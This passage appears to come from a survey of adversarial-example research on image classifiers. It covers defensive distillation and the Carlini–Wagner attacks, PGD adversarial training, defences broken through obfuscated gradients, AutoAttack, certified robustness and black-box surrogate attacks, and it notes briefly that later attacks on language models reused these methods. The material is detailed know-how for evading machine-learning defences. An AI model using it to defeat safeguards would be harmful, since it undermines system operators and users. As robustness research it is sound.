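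At T = 100, JSMA's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The gradients almost disappeared, with an average size below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images before distillation. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother network. They also argued that the defence "does not start an arms race", because even an attacker who knew about it had no clear way to exploit it.

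In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against FGSM, cutting its success rate on MNIST from 88% to under 1.5%. By then the defence had been public for eight months, and the first successful attack on it had been published a few days earlier.

### Why the old attacks failed

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) traced the effect to the size of the logits. During training, the softmax divides every logit by a temperature of 100, so the network learns to make its logits about 100 times larger to compensate. When the temperature goes back to 1, the division stops but the logits stay large. In their replication, the logits had an average total size of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

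Logits of 5, 3 and 1 would become 500, 300 and 100. The second class then has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers these programs use, so the computer stores it as zero. The first class has a probability of 1. The softmax is now saturated, so a small change to the image has no effect on any probability and the gradient is zero, which is a case of gradient masking.

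Yet multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which one is largest. Every image keeps its label, so every adversarial example still fools the model. Retraining moves the decision boundaries somewhat, but the vanishing gradients aren't evidence that it moves them further from the images.

Papernot and colleagues had come close to noticing the problem. When they introduced JSMA, they computed its derivatives from the logits because the softmax led to "extreme derivative values". But they later told Carlini and Wagner that they had used the probabilities when they tested distillation.

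The logit version of JSMA also fails on a distilled network, but for a different reason. It gives equal weight to changes in every class's logit, even if the class has no chance of being predicted. If changing a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and that of the least likely class by 15, the attack skips the pixel, although the least likely class would still be far behind. The distilled network's larger logits make such mistakes worse.

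Carlini and Wagner had to change the attack only slightly to make it work against the distilled network. They divided the logits by T before the softmax, took derivatives of the resulting probabilities, and ranked pixels individually by α − β. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of attempts, changing 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average, but they had tuned it for the distilled network.

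### Seven objectives

A month later, Carlini and Wagner published a general attack that needs no knowledge of the temperature. It starts from the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had set, which is to find the δ that

minimises D(x, x + δ)

such that C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

where D is a distance, C gives the network's label, t is the target label and n is the number of pixel values. Since a search can't follow the label condition directly, Carlini and Wagner replaced it with an objective f that is zero or less exactly when the label is t, and minimised

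‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where c is a constant that sets how much reaching the target matters compared with keeping the change small.

Many functions satisfy this definition of f. Earlier attacks had mostly used cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the target's probability. Carlini and Wagner tried seven functions on 1,000 randomly chosen cases. The table gives their results for an ordinary MNIST network and a random target label. The distances are averages over successful attempts only, so the averages for f₂, f₃ and f₄ leave out the harder images.

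| Objective | Success | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| f₁: cross-entropy for the target, shifted by a constant | 100% | 4.35 |
| f₂: largest other probability minus the target's, with a floor of 0 | 44% | 3.22 |
| f₃: smooth version of f₂ | 44% | 3.47 |
| f₄: 0.5 minus the target's probability, with a floor of 0 | 55% | 4.03 |
| f₅: based on the logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
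| f₆: largest other logit minus the target's, with a floor of 0 | 100% | 3.47 |
| f₇: smooth version of f₆ | 100% | 3.53 |

Carlini and Wagner put the difference in quality between the best and worst objectives at a factor of three. They call cross-entropy the worst, but it never failed, whereas f₂, f₃ and f₄ missed about half of the cases on a network with no defence at all. (Their printed formulas for f₁ and f₅ contain slips. Both objectives use the logarithm of the same probability, so it is unclear why their results differ.)

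With f₄, the target's probability barely changes near the original image, so c has to be very large, a million on average, for the search to move at all. The gradient grows exponentially closer to the target label. The same c is then far too large, and the search moves quickly to the target but does little to keep the change small. But the logits change at a nearly constant rate between the original image and the adversarial one, so a single c can suit the whole search.

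This also suggests why cross-entropy did better than the other probability-based objectives. The logarithm cancels the exponential in the softmax, so when the target's probability is tiny, cross-entropy is nearly equal to the largest logit minus the target's, much like f₆. But if a program rounds the probability to zero before taking the logarithm, that difference is lost. Carlini and Wagner found that L-BFGS failed on distilled networks with the standard loss and worked again with their own objective.

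Carlini and Wagner could not explain why FGSM still failed on distilled networks even after dividing the logits by T. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reported that a targeted version of FGSM does defeat distillation, and argued that success depends on having a target rather than on the attack's sophistication. There is some mathematical support for this, because when the network is almost certain of the correct label, the loss for that label is flat while the loss for a wrong label is still steep. If this explanation is right, distillation was even weaker than the first successful attack on it suggested.

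### The L2 attack in full

Carlini and Wagner chose f₆ and added one parameter, κ:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here x′ is the altered image and Z(x′)ᵢ is its logit for class i. The inner part is the *margin*, the amount by which the strongest other class leads the target. Suppose a photograph has logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "bird", and the target is "dog". The margin is 5 − 3 = 2, so f = 2 whether κ is 0 or 1, and the search changes the image to reduce the margin.

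Suppose that after some steps the logits are 3.9, 4.1 and 1. The label is now "dog" and the margin is −0.2. With κ = 0, f = max(−0.2, 0) = 0, its minimum, so the search only tries to shrink δ. With κ = 1, f = max(−0.2, −1) = −0.2, still above its minimum of −1, so the search keeps lowering f until "dog" leads by 1, for instance with logits of 3.5, 4.5 and 1. κ is the lead that the attacker demands, and a larger κ gives a more confident error but requires a larger perturbation.

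On a distilled network, the first margin would be 500 − 300 = 200. Its gradient is 100 times larger but points in the same direction, and dividing c by 100 offsets the increase.

Next, the pixels have to stay between 0 and 1. The obvious solution is to cut off any value that leaves the range after each step, but this interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner instead let the search adjust a new variable w for each pixel, which can take any value, and set

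xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. For example, w = 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, w = 2 gives 0.98, and w = 10 gives almost exactly 1. The whole attack is then to find the w that minimises

‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

The tanh substitution became a familiar feature of the attack, but it made little difference to the results. For f₆ and a random target, the average distance was 3.47 with tanh and 3.41 with simple clipping.

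The last unknown is c. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1, and when c was above 1 it always succeeded but changed the image more. Like Tabacof and Valle, Carlini and Wagner use a binary search to find the smallest c that works. They run 20 trials, each with up to 10,000 steps of Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size to each variable. They also start from several random points near the image to avoid getting stuck in a poor local minimum. They then round each pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels that an image file can store. Most earlier work had ignored this rounding, which can undo the attack when the perturbation is this small.

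### The L0 and L∞ versions

The L0 norm only counts changed pixels, so it has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack therefore runs the L2 attack repeatedly, starting with every pixel free to change. After each run, it estimates how much each pixel's change contributed to lowering f and fixes the least useful pixel at its original value for later runs. It stops when the L2 attack can no longer succeed with the remaining pixels. JSMA works in the opposite direction, starting with no pixels and adding them.

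L∞ causes a different problem because its gradient involves only the pixel with the largest change. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, a step that reduces the first change may increase the second, and the next step does the reverse, so the search makes no progress. The L∞ attack instead penalises every change above a threshold τ. It starts with τ = 1, lowers τ by 10% whenever all changes are below it, and stops when they are not.

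### What the attacks found

All three attacks reached the target label every time, on both ordinary and distilled networks. The table gives the average distances for a random target label.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

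Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "has added almost no value". That is slightly harsh for CIFAR-10, where the L2 distance nearly doubled. But even the larger distance of 0.60, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than three brightness levels out of 255.

The clearest evidence comes from varying the temperature T. The original JSMA's success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 0.45% at T = 100, which suggested that raising T strengthened the defence. With the L2 attack, however, the distance to the nearest adversarial example had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). The JSMA results therefore reflected how poorly its objective works with large logits and were almost no guide to how close the wrong labels were.

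The new attacks also mostly beat the old ones on undefended networks. Against Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, the L2 attack needed about a third of the change that DeepFool did (0.32 compared with 0.91). JSMA could not run on images of that size, because it would have to compare about 2³⁶ pairs of values at every step. The L∞ attack had less of an advantage, since an iterated version of FGSM came close to it and did better on the easiest CIFAR-10 targets. The new attacks usually took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier L2 and L∞ attacks, though never more than a few minutes per image.

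Such comparisons are hard to judge when attacks get different amounts of computing time. *AttackBench* (2024) found that papers on new attacks often allow them a different number of gradient computations from their rivals, which can unfairly favour one attack. Every distance in the table is also only an upper limit on the smallest change needed, because, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) explains, an attack of this kind can show that a change of a certain size is enough but not that a smaller one would fail. Researchers still use the L2 attack on new network designs, for example in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025).

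*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) points out that the margin objective still scales with the logits, so a sufficiently extreme rescaling could in principle defeat it as well. The paper therefore proposes a different loss.

### Confident errors that transfer

Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients, by making adversarial images on another network and transferring them. The smallest perturbations transfer poorly, but raising κ pushes the image well past the decision boundary, which makes transfer more likely. With κ = 20, the first network gives the target label at least e²⁰ (nearly 500 million) times the probability of any other label.

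Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary networks on separate halves of MNIST, attacked one and tried the resulting images on the other. The share that transferred rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20. When the second network was distilled, the share reached 100% at κ = 40. An attacker could therefore train an undefended surrogate, set κ high enough, and fool the distilled network every time. They recommended this as a standard test because it works even when a defence leaves the attacker with no gradient.

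In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel, who had helped invent the defence, acknowledged that attackers could evade it both by transfer and by direct optimisation, and attributed the second to gradient masking. Their new version keeps the temperature at 1. It runs the first network several times with random units switched off, to see how much its answers vary, and trains the second network to put doubtful inputs into an extra "outlier" class. On MNIST it caught or correctly labelled many attacked digits when the perturbation was small. Attacks transferred from surrogate models did about as well as direct ones, which suggests that the defence no longer relied on masked gradients. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 98.4% to 97.3%, and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack still succeeded for some values of κ.

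## PGD and the testing of defences, 2016 to 2020

The iterated attacks that defeated FGSM-trained networks take many small steps instead of FGSM's single large one. One of them, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), became the standard attack on image classifiers. Training against PGD became one of the few defences that remained effective, while most others failed against attackers who knew how the defence worked.

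### From one step to many

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the *basic iterative method*, which repeats FGSM in steps of one brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255. After each step, it clips the image so that every pixel stays within ε of its original value and within the 0 to 255 scale. With ε = 8, the attack takes ten steps, so a pixel can still change by the full 8 levels if one step goes the wrong way.

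They compared the two attacks on an ImageNet classifier, using 50,000 images. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even with the smallest budget, but larger budgets hardly reduced it further until ε passed 32. Accuracy then fell slowly to near zero at ε = 128, when people couldn't recognise the pictures either. The iterative method made finer changes and fooled the classifier more often than FGSM did, as long as ε stayed below 48.

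Kurakin and colleagues also tried a targeted version that aims for the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. In their later paper on adversarial training, they report that an ordinary classifier kept 25.9% accuracy under the untargeted version at ε = 16, but only 0.7% under the targeted one. The untargeted attack therefore failed on about a quarter of the images, even though adversarial examples existed within the same ε.

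A year later, Mądry and colleagues added a random starting point. PGD first moves every pixel by a random amount within the budget, then repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where L is the loss, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves the image to the nearest point within the budget. Under an L∞ budget, projecting is the same as clipping. Under an L2 budget, it means shrinking the whole perturbation, so if δ has length 10 and ε is 5, the attack halves every change.

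Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8, α = 2 and seven steps when training on CIFAR-10. With these settings, a pixel with brightness 100 has to stay between 92 and 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 103.

| Step | Sign of the gradient | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 105 | 105 |
| 2 | + | 107 | 107 |
| 3 | + | 109 | 108 |
| 4 | − | 106 | 106 |
| 5 | + | 108 | 108 |
| 6 | + | 110 | 108 |
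| 7 | + | 110 | 108 |

The sign can change, as it does at step 4, because the gradient for one pixel depends on all the other pixels, which have also changed. If the pixel had started at brightness 250, its upper limit would be 255, not 258.

The random start moves the attack away from the misleading gradients that FGSM training can create near the original image. It also lets the attacker run PGD many times from different points and keep the best result.

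### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues treated attack and training as two halves of a single problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the highest loss that an attacker can cause on one image within the budget. E is the average of these worst cases over all images, and training adjusts the parameters θ to make this average as small as possible. Suppose one set of parameters gives an image a loss of 0.1, which an attacker can raise to 3, while another set gives a loss of 0.3, which an attacker can raise only to 0.8. The first set is better by the standard of ordinary training, but the second is better under min-max training because its worst-case loss is lower.

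Both attack and training use PGD to search for the inner maximum. An attacker runs PGD on the image while keeping θ fixed. A defender runs it on each training image, replaces the image with the result, and adjusts θ slightly to lower the loss on it, then repeats this with the next images.

This procedure treats the perturbation as fixed while θ changes, although the worst perturbation depends on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions, where a change in θ that lowers the loss at the worst perturbation also lowers the worst-case loss. Its conditions don't quite hold here, since ReLU units have a corner at zero and PGD may stop at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on observing that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

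If training makes the worst-case loss for an image small enough, no attack within the budget can change its label. But this guarantee depends on the true maximum loss, which PGD might miss. The value of the defence therefore depends on how close PGD gets to that maximum.

### Is PGD the strongest attack of its kind?

Mądry and colleagues took a few images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each. The runs ended about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget, but all reached nearly the same loss, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They concluded that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss, is likely to do much better, and they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. A network that resists PGD should then resist all such attacks.

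Madry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist where none of their PGD runs landed. They compared their position with cryptography, which provides security only against attackers with limited computing power. The sample of images was also small. The networks had useful gradients, so the experiment couldn't show how well PGD would work against a defence that makes gradients unhelpful to an attacker.

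Their MNIST network classified 98.8% of ordinary digits correctly. Under attack with ε = 0.3, its accuracy fell to 93.2% when the attacker made one run of 40 steps, and to 89.3% when the attacker used 100 steps and the best of 20 starting points. On CIFAR-10, they compared three ways of training the same large network, with ε = 8 out of 255.

| Trained on | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
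|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network was more accurate on pictures attacked with FGSM than on untouched ones. This is the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues had found. PGD fooled the same network every time. Training with PGD gave partial protection, but it lowered accuracy on untouched pictures by about eight points and required seven extra gradient computations per training image.

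In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tried training on iterative attacks without any benefit, and suspected that they needed much larger models. Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST support this. The smallest networks they trained against PGD learned to give the same answer for every image, while larger ones learned to resist the attack. On CIFAR-10, making the network ten times wider raised its accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% without an attack, but only from 43.7% to 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

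The high MNIST figure is probably weak evidence about robustness on photographs. Mądry and colleagues found that the network's first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each of which set every pixel below a threshold to zero. Small changes to a blank pixel then have no effect. This works for digits because their pixels are nearly all black or white. Accuracy also dropped sharply once ε exceeded 0.3, the limit used in training. When the researchers built the same features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled those networks on every test image.

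### Defences that hide the gradient

Researchers proposed many alternatives, and by 2018 they normally tested these with PGD or a similar attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that were supposed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven of them relied on *obfuscated gradients*, the paper's term for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. The paper describes three forms and a way around each.

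**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step that has no useful derivative or that a computer can't calculate accurately. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.67 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero, even though raising it to 0.71 would add another 1.

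Athalye and colleagues got around this with *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which produces the network's output, and a backward pass, which calculates how much each layer contributed to that output. BPDA uses the real defence in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it replaces the step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation. For thermometer encoding, the approximation is a ramp that rises gradually with the pixel value.

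Other defences clean up the image, for instance with JPEG compression, before classifying it. Since the cleaned image looks much like the original, the substitute can be a function that changes nothing. The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and applies that gradient to the uncleaned one. This gradient is approximate, so the attack often needs more steps. The real defence has to stay in the forward pass, because using the substitute in both passes worked much less well or not at all against two of the defences.

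In its designers' tests on CIFAR-10, thermometer encoding had reached 50% accuracy alone and 80% with adversarial training, at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8 out of 255). BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. PGD training without the encoding achieves more than 30%. The designers had trained their network against their own, weaker attack, so it did not learn to resist a strong one.

**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that add randomness during classification. One defence resized each image by a random amount, then added a border of random width. A perturbation tuned to one random choice may fail on the next. Attackers can counter this with *expectation over transformation* (EOT), which computes the gradient for many random choices and follows the average. If five choices give a pixel gradients of 3, −1, 2, 4 and −2, the average is 1.2, so the attack makes the pixel brighter.

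The designers of the resizing defence considered attacking many random choices at once but dismissed this as computationally "impossible". Their strongest attack reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 32.8%. EOT reduced it to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier on all ten tries.

**Vanishing and exploding gradients** occur when a defence runs a long loop before it classifies. Defense-GAN, for example, searches a generator network's possible outputs for the image closest to the input, then classifies that image instead. The gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control as it passes back through the whole search.

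*Reparameterisation* avoids taking gradients through the defence's search loop. The attacker adjusts the generator's input z instead of the pixels, so every candidate image is one the generator can produce. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, so the attacker needs gradients only through the generator and the classifier. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits this way, which means that the principle behind Defense-GAN gives no protection. Defense-GAN's actual search is imperfect, however, and altered the digits enough to spoil the attack. The researchers then switched to BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time. BPDA also defeated PixelDefend, which cleans images with a different kind of generator.

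| Defence | Problem with the gradient | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 0% |
| JPEG compression and other image transformations | Shattered | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighbouring inputs | Shattered | 5% |
| Switching off random units | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
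| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| PGD training | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | 15% |

The datasets and budgets differ, so the rows don't form a ranking. The detector's designers told Athalye and colleagues that they hadn't meant it as a defence. The two defences that kept their reported accuracy were both forms of adversarial training. One of them, cascade training, reuses adversarial images made on an earlier network, though its reported accuracy was only 16%.

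Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence is masking its gradients:

- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradient search doesn't;
- a larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.

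The last is the most obvious, because an attacker who is allowed to change an image without limit can always replace it with a picture of something else. The second had already appeared in 2014, with Goodfellow's adversarially trained network.

### Thirteen more defences

After this, testing habits improved. Almost no papers on new defences included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences to find out whether the results had become reliable. Using existing techniques, they reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, mostly to the level of an undefended network. The designers had used adaptive attacks that were too weak, often because they had copied an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting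 it to their own. People who tested defences for language models later made the same mistake.

One of the thirteen defences deliberately obstructed the gradient. It kept only the largest tenth of the outputs in each layer and set the rest to zero. Even a tiny change to the image alters which outputs survive, so the loss forms many small, flat steps, and the gradient on one step can't be used to predict the next. Combined with adversarial training, this defence appeared to give 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the steps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. As with thermometer encoding, the added defence had made the adversarial training ineffective. The designers had relied on attacks transferred from another network, but these rarely succeed more than half the time, so they can hardly disprove a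 claim of 50% accuracy.

Another defence combined several networks, each of which answered a different yes-or-no question about the image. Its designers reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. The second figure should have been a warning, because a change of 0.5 per pixel is enough to turn any picture a uniform grey. The reported accuracies were too high because a series of exponentials and logarithms in the program made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations and used Carlini and Wagner's margin objective, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then ran the attack five times for each of the nine wrong labels and kept any success found along the way, which brought accuracy below 5%.

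One defence tried to detect adversarial images by comparing an image's logits with those of noisy copies, on the theory that noise disturbs adversarial images more than ordinary ones. It caught PGD attacks because PGD makes the network abnormally confident. It also caught attacks that minimise the change to the image, because these stop so close to the decision boundary that a little noise pushes the image back. Tramèr and colleagues evaded the detector by altering an image until its logits matched those of a genuine image from another class, averaging over the noise as they did so. The altered images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of them, although it was supposed to catch 71% of attacks.

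Even a careful evaluation could overestimate a defence. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the designers of one defence, which gave each class its own adversarially trained detector, "seemed to have done everything right", and at first expected it to survive. To fool this defence, an attacker must change the classifier's answer and get the detector for the new answer to accept the image. The designers' attack raised the scores of all the wrong detectors at once, which wasted much of its budget. Targeting one label at a time reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%. It reduced the accuracy of a second version from 55% to 37%, which is lower than with ordinary PGD training.

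These attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had used, but otherwise had little in common. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate such testing, because for any fixed attack, someone can build a defence that stops only that attack.

### AutoAttack

An automatic test can still catch many of the failures. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein built one called AutoAttack, described in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They wanted a minimum test that anyone could run without choosing settings, because a badly chosen setting can make a weak defence look strong.

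They blamed two features of ordinary PGD. One is the fixed step size. Large steps are good for exploring and small ones for refining, but PGD uses the same step throughout, even when it stops making progress. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far.

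The other is the loss. Cross-entropy and Carlini and Wagner's margin objective both depend on the size of the logits, which a defence can inflate, so Croce and Hein divide the margin by another difference between logits:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio". For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first label correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. If a defence multiplies all the logits by 100, the loss is −200/400, which is still −0.5.

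AutoAttack combines four attacks, and a network gets credit for an image only if it withstands all of them:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** guards against a badly chosen step size.
- **Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss** aims at nine wrong labels in turn and guards against defences that mask gradients by inflating the logits.
- **FAB** (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest change that alters the label, so it may succeed where raising the loss within a fixed budget fails.
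- **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that help, so it works even when the gradients are useless.

The table shows the accuracy of four networks under each attack. "Largest outputs only" is the defence with the field of flat steps.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
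| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Largest outputs only, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Another CIFAR-10 defence from 2020 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

The network in the last row had no robustness, yet the cross-entropy attack alone would have made it look by far the most robust on CIFAR-10. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained lost only one to three points from their previously reported accuracy.

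Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without adjusting it to any of them. For 48 of the networks, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the designers had reported, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases and more than thirty in eight. For the other network, which its designers had attacked from 180 starting points, accuracy was 0.03 percentage points higher than reported.

The third row also supports what Tramèr and colleagues said about automatic tests. AutoAttack reduced the defence's accuracy to 18.5%, while their hand-made attack reduced it to almost zero. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to detectors, which reject inputs as well as labelling them. It is therefore more reliable for showing that a defence fails than for showing that it works.

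### Certified robustness

A defence that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. *Certified robustness* rules this out for a given image by proving that no perturbation within the budget can change its label. For a linear classifier, the proof is a single sum. In the earlier example with 784 pixels, no attack within the budget can lower the score by more than 3.92, so any digit with a higher score is safe. Deep networks are harder to certify because the bounds on each layer's output tend to loosen from one layer to the next, so some researchers train networks to keep the bounds tight. For one such MNIST network, the proof covers 93.32% of test digits at ε = 0.3, and AutoAttack left it with 93.96% accuracy, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. However, Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that certified defences could not yet compete with adversarial training for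 large perturbations on CIFAR-10. Another approach, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, which allows a guarantee within a certain distance of the image. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), that distance is typically smaller than a change people could notice, and the method needs a lot of computation.

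### How robust image classifiers have become

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defences based on AutoAttack. They generally accept only networks that have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop, which excludes the main sources of obfuscated gradients. They also welcome results from adaptive attacks and list the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each defence.

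The most robust CIFAR-10 network in their collection dates from 2024. It correctly classifies 93.68% of unmodified images and 73.71% of images attacked at ε = 8/255. A network with standard training scores 94.78% and 0%, respectively. The 2017 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04% under AutoAttack, so the best result rose by about 30 points in seven years. Nearly all the top entries use variations of adversarial training, often with very large networks and additional training images, many of them synthetic.

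However, even the best network still fails on a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures under attack, and those pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels. Larger photographs are harder to defend. In Croce and Hein's tests, an adversarially trained ImageNet network from 2019 was right on 63.4% of ordinary photographs and 27.6% of attacked ones, even with half the attack budget used for CIFAR-10. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of image damage, but resistance to one kind of change may not carry over to another. Croce and colleagues give an example in which heavy artificial fog left an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 74.4% accuracy and three adversarially trained ones with 22% to 39%. In 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still concluded that no defence combined practical robustness, provable guarantees and the ability to scale to large models.

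All these figures depend on attack programs that work properly, and many don't. *AttackBench* compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each the same number of passes through the network. It scored them by how close their perturbations came to the smallest that any of the attacks had found, with 100% for always matching the smallest. None reached 100%, which supports combining several attacks. The top attacks all adjusted their step size as they ran, as Auto-PGD does.

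Different versions of the same attack could get very different scores. With an L1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes, the original Auto-PGD program scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in a popular software library scored 26%. That library started the attack five times by default instead of once, so the attack used up its allowance before trying smaller perturbations. On ImageNet with an L2 budget, the original program scored only 36.2%, while another library's version, which used the DLR loss by default, scored 95.9%. The tests also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. A researcher who used a weak version of an attack could therefore wrongly report that a network was robust.

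## Attacks without gradients, universal attacks and physical objects, 2016 to 2020

The strongest attacks on image classifiers assume that the attacker knows the network's parameters, can run a new search for every image and can edit the digital file. Real attackers may have none of these advantages. An attacker targeting a commercial image service can only upload pictures, and one targeting a car's camera has to alter an object beside the road. From 2016, researchers tested how well attacks work without each of these advantages. Attacks on language models later reused several of their methods.

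### Attacking a copy

Biggio's group had trained their surrogate on 100 real files. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, let the attacker generate most of the training data. To copy a classifier of handwritten digits that returns only labels, the attacker:

1. collects a few images, such as ten of each digit;
2. sends them to the target and records its labels;
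3. trains a surrogate on the labelled images;
4. uses the surrogate's gradient to shift every pixel of each image by a fixed amount, in the direction that changes the score for its label fastest, and adds the shifted images to the set;
5. returns to step 2.

The set doubles each round, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds. Step 4 puts the new images where the surrogate's output is changing, which is where the target's labels are most informative. When the researchers used random noise instead, the surrogate learned nothing useful.

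One target was a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. The researchers trained a surrogate starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The surrogate read only 67% of test digits correctly, yet MetaMind's classifier misclassified 78.72% of the FGSM images made on it. Evidently, a surrogate can be a poor classifier and still have decision boundaries roughly where the target's are. Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misread 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered digits, respectively, after 800 queries.

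These were easy targets, though. The researchers had trained all three models themselves on MNIST, using the companies' tools. The perturbation was large (ε = 0.3), and Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a form of logistic regression, like the surrogate used against it.

Attacks computed on the copy also bypassed masked gradients. Papernot and colleagues trained a network on FGSM images with ε = 0.15, then attacked it with ε = 0.3. FGSM succeeded 10.12% of the time using the network's own gradients and 38.54% of the time using the copy's.

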